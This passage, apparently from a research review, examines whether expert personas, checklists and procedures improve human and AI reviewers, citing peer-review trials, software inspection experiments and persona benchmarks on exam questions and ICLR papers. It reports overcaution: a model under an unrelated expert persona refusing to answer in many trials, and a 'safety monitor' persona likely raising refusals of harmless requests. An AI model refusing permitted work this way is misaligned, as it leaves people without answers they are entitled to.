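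*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar trial at BMJ Open. A PhD student who had worked on reporting guidelines for two years checked each manuscript against eight CONSORT items and wrote a point-by-point list of what was missing, with examples of good wording. The editor sent this list to the authors with the ordinary reviews. After revision, these manuscripts adequately covered an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 in the control group.

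That trial had only 24 manuscripts, and the journal rejected six of them before revision. Blanco and colleagues gave those six assumed final scores, with higher scores for worse manuscripts, because they considered rejecting a poor report a success. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain. Still, the trial found an effect even though authors and editors could have diluted this intervention as they diluted the reminders.

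These results fit a simple explanation. If reviewers only receive a list and don't mention an item, the item may have been fine or they may never have looked. If they must answer every item, they have to find the relevant passage, or at least pretend to have found it. They also no longer choose what to check, a choice that habits and expectations can easily distort.

But none of these trials compared the same list with and without required answers, so the explanation rests on comparisons between studies. The people who used the lists also differed from ordinary reviewers. The statistician in the 2011 trial was an expert in research methods, and Blanco and colleagues used a specialist in the checklist itself. COBPeer is the best evidence that expertise isn't essential, because beginners used it.

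This distinction matters when checklist trials are pooled. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) estimated that checklists improved manuscripts by 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.61, and concluded that they had no effect. But the estimate combines only two trials, both from *Medicina Clínica*. In one, reviewers received a checklist they were free to ignore, and in the other, a statistician used a checklist to write a whole review. We can learn little about either intervention from the average of the two.

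Blanco and colleagues mention that some editors fear reviewers who must check reporting will comment less on a study's importance and novelty. The COBPeer study can't show whether this happens, because the beginners had no other reviewing task. A journal can avoid the problem by giving the checks to a separate person, as Chauvin and colleagues recommend.

### What the statistician added

The 2007 trial seems to support expert personas, since adding a statistician improved manuscripts several times as much as sending a checklist. The gains were largest where one would expect a statistician to help, such as the description of quantitative methods and the study design. Bruce and colleagues combined this trial with an earlier one at the same journal and estimated a benefit of 0.58 standard deviations (0.19 to 0.98).

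But the statistician was an extra reviewer, so the control manuscripts had two reviewers and the others had three. A third clinician might have produced some of the same improvement, but Cobo and colleagues didn't test this. The statisticians also had real training and a narrower job than the clinicians. A prompt that begins "You are a statistician" can reproduce the narrower job, but the model must already have the training.

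This result is compatible with the weak link between credentials and review quality found among reviewers at the Annals of Emergency Medicine, because the trial added someone with skills the clinical reviewers may have lacked.

### Training and mentoring

Training is meant to change the reviewer rather than the task. A Cochrane review by Hesselberg and colleagues (2023), *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, covered ten randomized trials with 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts. It found that training may have little or no effect on how editors and others rate reviews. The only evidence on error detection came from the BMJ trial, in which trained reviewers found about half an error more per paper. Cochrane has low certainty in both findings, mainly because most of the trials were small and left out important information.

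Even mentoring by excellent reviewers has not clearly helped. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, randomly assigned new reviewers at the Annals of Emergency Medicine to standard written materials alone or to the same materials plus a mentor from the top 5% of the journal's reviewers. Each mentored reviewer was to discuss their first three reviews with a mentor who was reviewing the same manuscript.

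Editors gave the 24 mentored reviewers an average of 3.5 out of 5 and the 22 others 3.4. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 0.6, so the trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit. It also measured editors' ratings, not errors found. The mentors decided what to discuss, and the pairs were in contact only 2.6 times on average, so a new reviewer could have received encouragement and a few style tips without learning to check anything new.

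Very short, specific training did better in one experiment. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, showed public health professors a video about the NIH's scoring system. Those who watched it scored more accurately, agreed with each other more and spent longer reading the criteria than those who didn't. Cochrane considers the evidence on agreement very uncertain, and its estimated range for the effect includes zero. The task was also to match descriptions of proposals to the right score, which is very different from finding a hidden flaw.

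### Reading as a designer, a tester or a user

Software engineers have come closer to testing a persona. Before writing a program, developers often describe what it should do in a requirements document, which inspectors check for defects. In perspective-based reading, each inspector reads the document as someone who will later depend on it, either a designer who has to build the system from it, a tester who has to check the finished system against it, or a user who has to operate the system.

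Each role comes with a procedure. The inspector who reads as a tester writes test cases from the requirements, rather than just thinking like a tester. Suppose a document requires a cash machine to reject an invalid card. To write a test, the inspector needs to know what counts as invalid and what the machine should do with the card. If either is missing from the document, the inspector can't finish the test and has found a defect that someone who only read the sentence could easily miss.

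In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues (1996) tried the method with professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The developers inspected some documents in their usual way and others from an assigned perspective. Teams that combined the three perspectives found significantly more of the defects than teams using their usual methods.

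The experiment changed the developers' usual method in several ways at once, giving them a role, a procedure and a new reason to read actively. The teams may have done better because the roles led people to different defects, which would support using a panel of personas, or because writing a test or drafting a design makes anybody read more carefully.

In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) tested the first explanation by assigning 30 graduate students to the three perspectives, ten to each. Students in the user role wrote use cases (descriptions of how someone would use the system), testers divided the possible inputs into groups to test, and designers drew up a structured model of the system.

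The three groups did not differ significantly in the share of defects they found, the number they found per hour, or which defects they found. If that holds generally, three testers should find about as many defects as a tester, a designer and a user. Each extra reader may still find more defects, because individuals differ, but giving readers different roles would add little.

Thirty students is a small sample, and finding no difference doesn't prove that the perspectives are the same, though the researchers' simulations suggested that their tests could have detected fairly small differences. Professionals with years of experience in testing or design might still differ more than students who had just learned a technique.

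*Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) reports an earlier experiment that used procedures without roles. Some inspectors each followed a set of steps for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types or missing functions. Others used a general checklist or no particular method. The inspectors with specific steps found more faults overall, and they were no worse than the others at finding faults that their steps didn't target. Those with the general checklist did no better than those with no particular method.

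Together, these experiments suggest that most of the benefit comes from the procedure rather than the role. Inspectors benefited from specific steps without a role, and changing the role along with its procedure made no clear difference to which defects they found. The experiments also show that a checklist isn't enough if it is too general to act on. None of them included a group that read "as a tester" without any procedure, which would be the most direct human equivalent of a bare persona prompt.

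### Assigned critics and real ones

A devil's advocate is closer to a role without a procedure. Groups sometimes appoint one member to argue against the majority, hoping everyone will think harder about the decision. The advocate gets a position to defend but usually no steps for finding evidence to support it.

*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that had a real dissenter with groups that had an appointed devil's advocate. Some groups didn't know what their advocate really thought, some knew that the advocate privately disagreed with the assigned position, and some knew that the advocate agreed with it. The real dissenter stimulated the group's thinking more than any of the three kinds of advocate, including the one who believed the position. Even a sincere argument therefore seems to lose some of its effect when people know it was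 assigned.

In a related study from the same year, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, Nemeth, Connell and colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. A group could therefore become more confident without examining its position any better.

Both studies measured how the dissenter affected other people's thinking, not how many flaws the advocate found, so they don't show that an appointed critic reads less carefully than a sincere one. They are more relevant to how people respond to a review. An editor who knows that a reviewer was told to attack the paper may discount a valid criticism as part of the role. The same could happen to the Guardian in Sankaralingam's proposal, whose prompt tells it to kill every paper it reads.

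### Prediction for persona prompts

Requiring specific checks should raise a model's detection rate more than giving it an expert title does. The checks should improve the model's ability to tell real flaws from sound work, as well as lowering its threshold for reporting a flaw. The advantage should be greatest for flaws that the instruction names and the model can check by looking something up or comparing two passages. Requiring answers to vague questions, such as whether a report describes harms fully, may mostly produce false alarms. There is no reason to expect much improvement on flaws that no check covers.

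Asking for an answer and a supporting passage for each checklist item should help more than just naming a standard ("review this according to CONSORT"). The difference could be smaller for models than for human reviewers, who are unpaid and work to deadlines, because a model may follow even a casual suggestion. When a prompt includes both a persona and a procedure, most of the benefit should remain if a developer deletes only the persona.

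Developers can test this with the design that Cobo and colleagues used to test statisticians and checklists. They would run one model on the same documents with a plain prompt, with an expert title, with required checks, and with both, and compare detection and false alarm rates. If the title matters, it should improve results both with and without the checks.

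## Expert personas on questions with known answers

Most tests of expert personas use exam questions because exams come with an answer key. A researcher can ask a model the same questions with and without a persona and compare the number of correct answers.

### Why imitation looked promising

Models learn from writers of very different ability, so it seemed plausible that a model would answer better when told to write as a more able writer. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) summarises two encouraging early results from 2023. Salewski and colleagues found that personas from the right field outperformed personas from other fields. Xu and colleagues got better answers by giving the model a detailed description of a suitable expert for each question.

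*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and found gaps in the evidence. Fifteen had tested only OpenAI models, often without specifying which ones. Some, including the paper by Salewski's group, did not test the model without a persona for comparison. If a chemist persona makes answers to legal questions worse, a lawyer persona will seem helpful by comparison even if it has no effect. In Xu's study, another model judged the answers and may have given higher scores to those that sounded expert.

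*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts with and without a persona, trying 162 personas on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to physics. It used open models from four families (FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5). None of the personas did significantly better than the prompt without one, and some did worse. Personas from the question's field did slightly better than others. Prompts that described the model's audience worked slightly better than prompts that gave the model a role.

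Accuracy rose considerably when Zheng and colleagues picked the best persona for each question after seeing the results, but using 162 personas also gives a model 162 chances to be right. Even a model that guesses at random among four options has a 76% chance of getting a question right at least once in five tries. When the researchers tried to pick the best persona in advance, their methods often did no better than choosing a persona at random.

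### The Wharton report

Basil and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the kind of prompt that AI companies have recommended. They used six models from 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions were the 198 in GPQA Diamond, which cover biology, physics and chemistry, and 300 on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

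Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt. Co-author Lennart Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that a model may answer a hard question correctly only a few times in 25 or 30 attempts. A single run could therefore easily make a useless prompt look good.

Of the twelve prompts, one had no persona, eight described a world-class expert in a particular field, and three described people with little knowledge: a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

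On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably improved any model's accuracy. The only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4, p = 0.005). The gain was probably luck or a quirk of that model. If none of 50 comparisons had a real effect, at least one p-value that low would still appear about a fifth of the time.

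On MMLU-Pro, expert personas didn't significantly help five of the six models, and nine comparisons showed a significant loss. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored somewhat higher with all five expert personas reported for it, and the engineering expert raised its accuracy by 8.9 points (3.3 to 14.8). But it used that persona for all 300 questions, including those on law and chemistry, so better access to engineering knowledge can't fully explain the gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain.

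Basil and colleagues also compared expert personas from matching, adjacent and unrelated fields. For a physics question, these were experts in physics, mathematics and economics. None of the three kinds significantly beat the prompt without a persona on GPQA Diamond. With an unrelated expert persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. An AI reviewer with a statistician persona might likewise ignore a mistake in the biology.

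Personas with little knowledge often lowered accuracy. All three did so for o4-mini on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler persona did so in four of the six models overall.

The baseline in this experiment wasn't entirely neutral, because the standard system prompt for GPQA already described the model as "a very intelligent assistant". A persona might add more to a prompt without that description. Still, developers deciding whether to add "world-class expert" to an ordinary prompt are making much the same comparison.

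### Three measures of a persona's effect

A persona can fail to help in several ways. Luz de Araujo and colleagues therefore defined three measures, each for a particular model and task:

expertise advantage = accuracy with a matching expert persona − accuracy without a persona

robustness = the lowest value of (accuracy with an irrelevant persona − accuracy without a persona)

fidelity = (pairs of personas in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) ÷ all pairs

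An irrelevant persona gives the model a name or a favourite colour, which should make no difference to its answers. Ideally, the expertise advantage is at least zero and robustness is exactly zero. Fidelity, also known as Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether personas that ought to know more score higher.

Suppose a model gets 72% of algebra questions right without a persona and 73% as an algebra expert. Its expertise advantage is 1 point. If it gets 71% when its name is Gustavo and 66% when its name is Yumi, its robustness is −6 points, because the lower of those scores is 6 points below its score without a persona. If it gets 70% as a history expert and 74% as a geometry expert, we can also calculate fidelity. Geometry is closer to algebra than history is, so the scores should rise from history to geometry to algebra. Two of the three pairs are in that order and one is reversed,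 so fidelity is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues applied these measures to nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. In most cases, matching personas made no significant difference to accuracy. Depending on the model and type of expert, they significantly reduced it in 0% to 22% of the tasks. Gemma-2-27B did significantly worse as a highly specialised expert in 22% of the tasks and better in half as many.

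The most promising personas were written separately for each question. Another model read the question and named a suitable expert, sometimes one as specialised as an expert in Minoan civilisation. The more specialised of these personas produced small but significant gains on average, while fixed personas such as "expert in history" did not. However, a persona written this way contains a hint. Calling the model an expert in the properties of the ceiling function reveals which mathematics the question needs. A developer can't write such a hint for a flaw nobody has found yet.

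Irrelevant details (a name or favourite colour) significantly lowered accuracy in 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. The robustness measure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it uses the worst of twelve names or six colours, and one of them will often do badly by chance. But chance can't explain a drop of almost 30 points on tasks with hundreds of questions. Some of the drop may come from answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read.

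Larger models were no more robust. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes helped the two with at least 70 billion parameters but tended to harm the smaller ones.

Fidelity was mostly weak. On average, each step up in education raised accuracy by 0.7 points, each step up in match to the field by 0.2 points, and each step up in specialisation by 0.8 points.

### Lower exam scores and more refusals

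Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report a clearer loss. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a minimal one such as "You are a mathematician" and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words). These headline figures appear to come from Qwen2.5-7B. The effect varied widely among the five models for which the paper gives full results:

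| Model | MMLU accuracy, default prompt | MMLU accuracy, matched persona | Harmful requests refused, default prompt | Harmful requests refused, matched persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 60.3% | 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 85.5% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 52.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

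Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. That is possible, but part of the drop in accuracy probably comes from how the models were tested. The models didn't write out any reasoning. The researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and counted the most probable letter as the answer, so anything that disturbs those probabilities can lower the score.

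Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The persona for those questions was a long description of a helpful assistant, not a social scientist. With the same description, the model still got 68.0% of the miscellaneous questions right. The drop looks more like a quirk of the scoring than an effect of expertise. Removing the model's default system prompt without adding a persona also lowered its accuracy by 4.4 points.

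The gains in writing are less solid than the paper's title suggests. Hu and colleagues had a model score answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational tasks in eight categories, on a scale from 1 to 10. They report that long personas raised scores in five categories, including writing, role-play and extracting information from text, and lowered them in coding, mathematics and the humanities. Each category has only ten tasks. In the comparison of five models, the matching persona raised the writing score of Qwen2.5-7B by 0.1 and lowered the writing scores of the other four. With matching personas, Mistral-7B scored lower in all eight categories.

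Safety improved more consistently, except in the two DeepSeek models, which refused almost nothing under any prompt. With a "safety monitor" persona, refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. The full version of this persona includes an instruction to check each request for potential risks. Lowering the threshold for refusing by about half a standard deviation would produce the same rise, but it would also increase refusals of harmless requests, which the test didn't include.

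Hu and colleagues built PRISM to keep the gains without the losses. It trains a model to reproduce its better persona answers without the persona prompt, and adds a switch that turns this behaviour off when it isn't expected to help. With PRISM, MMLU accuracy stayed within half a point of the original for all five models.

### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models haven't made expert personas more useful on questions with known answers. Kassis tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on 4,488 questions from nine scientific tasks. Each question came with one of five system prompts: "You are a helpful assistant", a one-sentence expert persona, a long guide to scientific rigour, a full profile of the matching profession, or a profile of an unrelated one. The full profiles were about 2,500 words long and covered a profession's workflows, tools and common pitfalls.

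The matching profile scored 0.6 points below the plain prompt on average (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2) and 0.5 points below the one-sentence persona, which puts the one-sentence persona about 0.1 points below the plain prompt. The unrelated profile scored slightly higher than the matching one. Full profiles also made each successful answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much.

In a separate test with 60 bioinformatics problems, the model could use software tools but had a limited budget of time and tokens. It solved 46.7% with a bioinformatician's profile and 56.7% without it. The profile took up part of the budget at every step, and attempts with it ran out of time or tokens more often. Only one run had a detailed breakdown, and in that run the two prompts did about equally well among the attempts that finished.

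Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026), in *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, tested whether personas can make models worse. They assigned roles from kindergarten student to university teacher to small versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3, and asked them 1,568 school exam questions. The role made almost no difference to accuracy. Gemma 4 averaged 88.4% across the six roles and 89.0% without a role, and the other two models were just as stable. When prompted as young children, the models could write childlike prose and still solve A-level problems.

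This seems to conflict with Basil and colleagues' finding that low-knowledge personas lowered accuracy. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. "You are a kindergarten student" only names a role, while the prompt about a toddler who believes the moon is made of cheese also includes a false belief. The studies also used different models and questions of different difficulty.

Explicit limits had a much larger effect on two of the models. When Sarapat and colleagues told the models to reply "idk" to questions beyond the role's ability, accuracy on those questions fell from 84% to 37% for Gemma 4 and from 90% to 43% for Qwen3.5, but hardly changed for OLMo 3. Gemma 4's accuracy also fell by 12 points on questions that the role should have been able to answer.

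### What a persona can and cannot change

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and the prompt "You are a world-class physicist" includes no information about physics.

A persona can therefore lower a score much more than it can raise it. Suppose a model has learned enough to answer 75 of 100 exam questions, and answers 72 of them correctly with a plain prompt. Apart from lucky guesses, a persona can add at most three correct answers, but it can remove up to 72 by making the model refuse, pretend not to know the answer or follow a wrong line of reasoning. The refusals by Gemini 2.5 Flash and the "idk" answers by Gemma 4 are losses of this kind, since the prompts didn't erase anything the models had learned.

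How much an expert persona can help depends on how much of the model's knowledge the plain prompt leaves unused. The wording and options of a multiple-choice question already point to the relevant facts. In an open-ended task, the model must decide what is worth mentioning, so a persona might help more.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the answers from 1 to 5. A simple expert persona raised the average depth score from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the average clarity score from 4.90 to 4.72, while the average accuracy score stayed at 4.05.

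Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found larger gains in expert depth for most of the eight models they tested on tasks from real conversations. The gain was 8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 11 for Gemini 3 Flash and around 19 for four Qwen3.5 models. Llama-3.3-70B gained only 1 point, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't gain at all. In one example, a user wanted a framework for predicting sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. With "as a data scientist" added to the prompt, the answer included a warning that the standard fluid treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury. Without those words, the answer described a generic prediction method. The added words don't mention fluids, so the warning must have come from what the model had already learned.

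*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) compared internal activity in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with and without occupational roles. Each role produced a stable pattern, distinguishable even from that of a closely related job. A persona can therefore reliably change a model's internal state without changing its exam score.

### Answering questions and finding flaws

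These results may not apply to AI reviewers, because answering a question is a different task from finding a flaw. A reviewer with a forty-page report has to decide which of several hundred claims to check, whereas a model taking an exam is given the question. A persona could affect which claims the reviewer checks without improving the model's exam performance.

Multiple-choice exams also can't detect a change in how strict a model is, because the model has to pick one option whatever its threshold. If personas mainly make reviewers stricter or more lenient, exam scores will stay flat while reviews change a good deal. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) found that medical personas improved models' performance on critical care tasks by up to about 20% and worsened it on primary care tasks by a similar amount. A shift in threshold could explain both results, since a persona that makes a model quicker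 to treat a case as urgent would improve performance when most cases are urgent and worsen it when most are not.

One of Kassis's nine tasks, judging whether laboratory protocols contained errors, is closer to reviewing. Giving Gemini 3.8 Flash the matching professional profile changed its accuracy by −1.3 points (−4.8 to +2.3). This is some evidence against a large benefit, but the model had to give a verdict on a protocol rather than list the flaws in a long document. Overall accuracy also wouldn't show whether the persona caught more errors while raising more false alarms.

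The objection therefore limits what the exam results can show, but they still bear on whether a persona helps a model recognise flaws. Even a reviewer looking at the right sentence needs knowledge to see what is wrong with it. If "You are a world-class physicist" doesn't help a model answer physics questions, it is unlikely to help it recognise an error in physics. Any benefit would have to come from changing which passages the model examines or how readily it reports problems.

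### Which predictions these results bear on

Research on credentials predicted that changing the title in a persona would make little difference to how well a model tells flawed points from sound ones. The prediction holds up well on exam questions, the nearest available test. Models usually scored about the same with an expert persona from the right field as with one from the wrong field, except when the wrong persona led them to refuse to answer.

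Titles do seem to affect writing. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared prompts that called a model "world-class" with prompts that called it "skilled". Judges preferred the "world-class" version in 61.2% of comparisons, against 50% if the wording made no difference. They preferred it in 74.4% of essay comparisons but only 54.4% of translation comparisons, and chance could explain the translation result. A better essay isn't necessarily more accurate, but a developer who judges an AI reviewer by how good its reports sound could easily prefer the grander title.

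These results all fit the prediction that a persona can't supply missing knowledge, but none of the studies tested it on facts that the model was shown to lack.

The planted-error studies suggest that a model imitating human experts might miss as many errors as they do. This is less likely when the prompt gives only the expert's title, because the three models in the kindergarten experiment barely imitated even a child's limits. It remains possible when a detailed persona describes what the expert doesn't know.

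Exam questions don't test the prediction that telling a model what to check works better than giving it an expert title. But Ji and colleagues found that personas may interfere with instructions. They gave models the same tasks with and without a persona, and added rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly eight sentences or avoiding commas. With a persona, the share of answers that followed the rules fell in all eight models, by 17 to 30 percentage points (17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 20 for GPT-5.4). The drop was larger for rules about what the text contained than for rules about its outer format. Checking every number in an abstract is a different kind of instruction from avoiding commas, and models may follow it more reliably. Still, a developer who puts an expert title above a checklist should test whether the model still completes the checklist.

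## AI reviewers with personas judging conference papers

Accept-or-reject verdicts on papers, unlike exam answers, can show whether a persona makes a model stricter. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) had the open model gpt-oss-120b review 1,963 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2025 and compared its verdicts with the papers' actual outcomes.

The model reviewed the papers with a default prompt and with a dozen personas. The theorist focused on logic and the coherence of ideas, the empiricist on data and statistics, and the pedagogical reviewer on clear writing. The critical reviewer looked for flaws, and the permissive one gave authors the benefit of the doubt. These prompts describe what to look at as well as who the reviewer is, so they give the model more than just an expert title.

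| Reviewer | Verdicts matching the outcome | Balanced accuracy | Elo rating by an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 70.6% | 71.5% | 1136 |
| Theorist | 71.9% | 72.1% | 1463 |
| Pedagogical | 70.3% | 68.9% | 1256 |
| Empiricist | 67.6% | 66.1% | 1558 |
| Critical | 53.6% | 50.1% | 423 |
| Permissive | 46.8% | 50.3% | 880 |
| Majority vote of all personas | 75.1% | 75.2% | not rated |
| Metareviewer combining all reviews | 81.8% | 80.1% | 1657 |
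| Average human reviewer | 83.9% | 84.1% | 540 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the other papers that it rejects.

### How a moved threshold explains the extremes

ICLR had accepted 893 of the papers, and the other 1,070 were rejected or withdrawn. Rejecting every paper would match the outcome 54.5% of the time, and accepting every paper would match it 45.5%. The critical and permissive personas scored close to these figures. Their balanced accuracy was about 50%, the score any reviewer gets by giving every paper the same verdict.

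A large enough shift in threshold would have this effect even if the model were just as good at telling strong papers from weak ones. Suppose a reviewer is right about 71.5% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 71.5% of the others, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. If its threshold shifted by three standard deviations towards rejection, it would accept fewer than 1% of the papers that ICLR accepted, and its verdicts would match the outcome 54.8% of the time. If the threshold shifted by the same amount towards acceptance, they would match 45.9% of the time. In both cases, d′ would still be about 1.1.

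The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because at such extreme thresholds good and poor reviewers both have a balanced accuracy of about 50%. The reported precision is weak evidence that the personas could still distinguish better papers from worse ones to some degree. It implies that ICLR had accepted nearly all of the very few papers the critical persona accepted, and had rejected nearly all of the few the permissive persona rejected.

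The theorist, pedagogical and empiricist personas differed much less from the default. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so chance could explain the theorist's small lead, though probably not the empiricist's three-point deficit. The rest of the prompt mattered at least as much as the persona. The pedagogical persona's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 75.5 to 68.2 when Sahu and colleagues added ICLR's guidelines and a summary of related literature. The same additions raised the theorist's F1 score from 67.4 to 71.9.

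The three personas also became more lenient after reading a rebuttal that another AI agent wrote for the authors. They accepted more of both the good and the bad papers, and their F1 scores fell by 5 to 10 points.

### Where the 81.8% came from

A simple majority vote of all the personas matched the outcome 75.1% of the time, 4.5 points more than the default reviewer. A metareviewer, another copy of the model with a job like an area chair's, did best at 81.8%. It read all the reviews and the rebuttal, checked the reviewers' claims against the paper and the literature summary, discarded unsupported claims, and weighed the rest by importance. Any of these steps could have produced the gain over the majority vote.

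We can't attribute even the gain from the majority vote to the personas, because the paper doesn't report results for a panel of repeated default reviews as a control. Pooling several reviews can cancel random errors whether or not the reviewers have different personas. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that another automated reviewer, based on o4-mini, worked best when a meta-review combined five reviews.

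The metareviewer's decisions also depended surprisingly heavily on which reviews it was given. With reviews from only the three best personas, its decisions matched ICLR's 74.8% of the time. Adding one more review, apparently the default reviewer's, cut this to 61.2%. The precision and recall figures imply that, with the added review, it accepted about two thirds of the papers that ICLR had not accepted.

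### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Conference decisions are a weak measure of how many flaws a reviewer finds. A program committee may reject a sound paper because the result is dull, or accept a flawed one because the idea is exciting. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers unrelated to the training method of the same name, found that accepted papers received higher novelty scores in their reviews as well as better scores for flaws. The NeurIPS experiments also suggest that another committee would have reversed many of the decisions. In the ReviewerToo sample, almost half of the papers that ICLR didn't accept had been withdrawn, and Sahu and colleagues counted these as rejections. The human reviewers also had an advantage, because ICLR had used their reviews to make the decisions.

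One review that Sahu and colleagues published illustrates the problem. ICLR rejected a paper on small models for watermarking images, although its human reviewers had all been favourable. The pedagogical persona also recommended rejection, which counts as a success in the accuracy figure. But it did so partly because line numbers appeared in the text and the figures were missing, and both problems probably arose when ReviewerToo converted the paper to Markdown, a plain text format, before the model read it.

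The theorist and empiricist personas both noticed that a paper gave no confidence intervals, but the theorist recommended rejection and the empiricist recommended acceptance. A difference in verdicts therefore doesn't show that two personas detect different errors.

Scores and error detection can move in opposite directions. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that giving AI reviewers a paper's figures as well as its text slightly raised their scores but reduced the number of errors they detected.

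### What an AI judge rewards

Sahu and colleagues also measured the quality of the written reviews. A language model compared pairs of anonymous reviews of the same paper for depth, actionable suggestions, balance, clarity and helpfulness to the authors. The researchers then converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

The ratings were only weakly related to how often the verdicts matched the outcome. The empiricist had the highest rating of any single persona, although its verdicts matched less often than the default's. It was rated 422 points above the default, so the judge should prefer its reviews about 92% of the time. Only the top 1% of human reviewers had more accurate verdicts than average human reviewers, but the average reviewers' rating was so low that the judge should prefer their reviews to the metareviewer's only about once in 600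 comparisons.

None of the judge's five criteria measures whether the criticisms are correct. Requiring balance also puts a reviewer that reports only flaws at a disadvantage, even if every flaw is real. This may partly explain the critical persona's very low rating. Sahu and colleagues inspected 5% of the judgments and disagreed with fewer than 3% of those, which suggests that the judge applied the criteria as intended, but the criteria still don't measure how well a reviewer detects errors.

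AI judges may also favour a confident style. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers rewrote papers without changing their content. AI reviewers preferred the versions with more confident language, often enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance. An AI judge that compares reviews could have the same preference, and an expert persona is likely to make a review sound more confident.

### Which words make a model stricter

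A larger experiment on conference papers, *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026), separated expertise from strictness. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 7,083 ICLR 2024 papers from 1 to 10 under ten prompts. The table compares its scores with the average human score for each paper. The rank correlation measures how similarly the model and the human reviewers ordered the papers, so a uniform change in strictness doesn't affect it.

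| Prompt | Average score above the human average | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.33 | 0.423 |
| Domain expert | 1.36 | 0.415 |
| Critical | 0.75 | 0.403 |
| Reviewer and ethics guidelines | 1.40 | 0.399 |
| Same guidelines, plus area chair guidance | 0.20 | 0.387 |

The domain expert prompt, which emphasised technical depth and knowledge of the field, changed almost nothing. The critical prompt lowered the average score by 0.58 points and the area chair guidance lowered it by 1.20, but the ordering of the papers barely changed. The area chair guidance included instructions to be selective and to choose the lower rating when undecided, so it set the threshold directly.

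When the model scored soundness separately, however, its rank correlation with human scores fell from 0.348 with the standard prompt to 0.229 with the critical one. Soundness is the score most closely related to finding flaws, so this counts against using a harsh prompt for oversight, although agreement with human scores is only an indirect measure of how well a model finds flaws.

Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, identified which sentences in a strict persona affect the grades a model gives. They had models grade a computer vision exam taken by 570 students, using a reference solution and a marking scheme. The first of the persona's three sentences called the model a harsh teaching assistant, the second told it to award the minimum defensible score for incomplete or faulty work, and the third forbade partial credit for code that didn't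 run.

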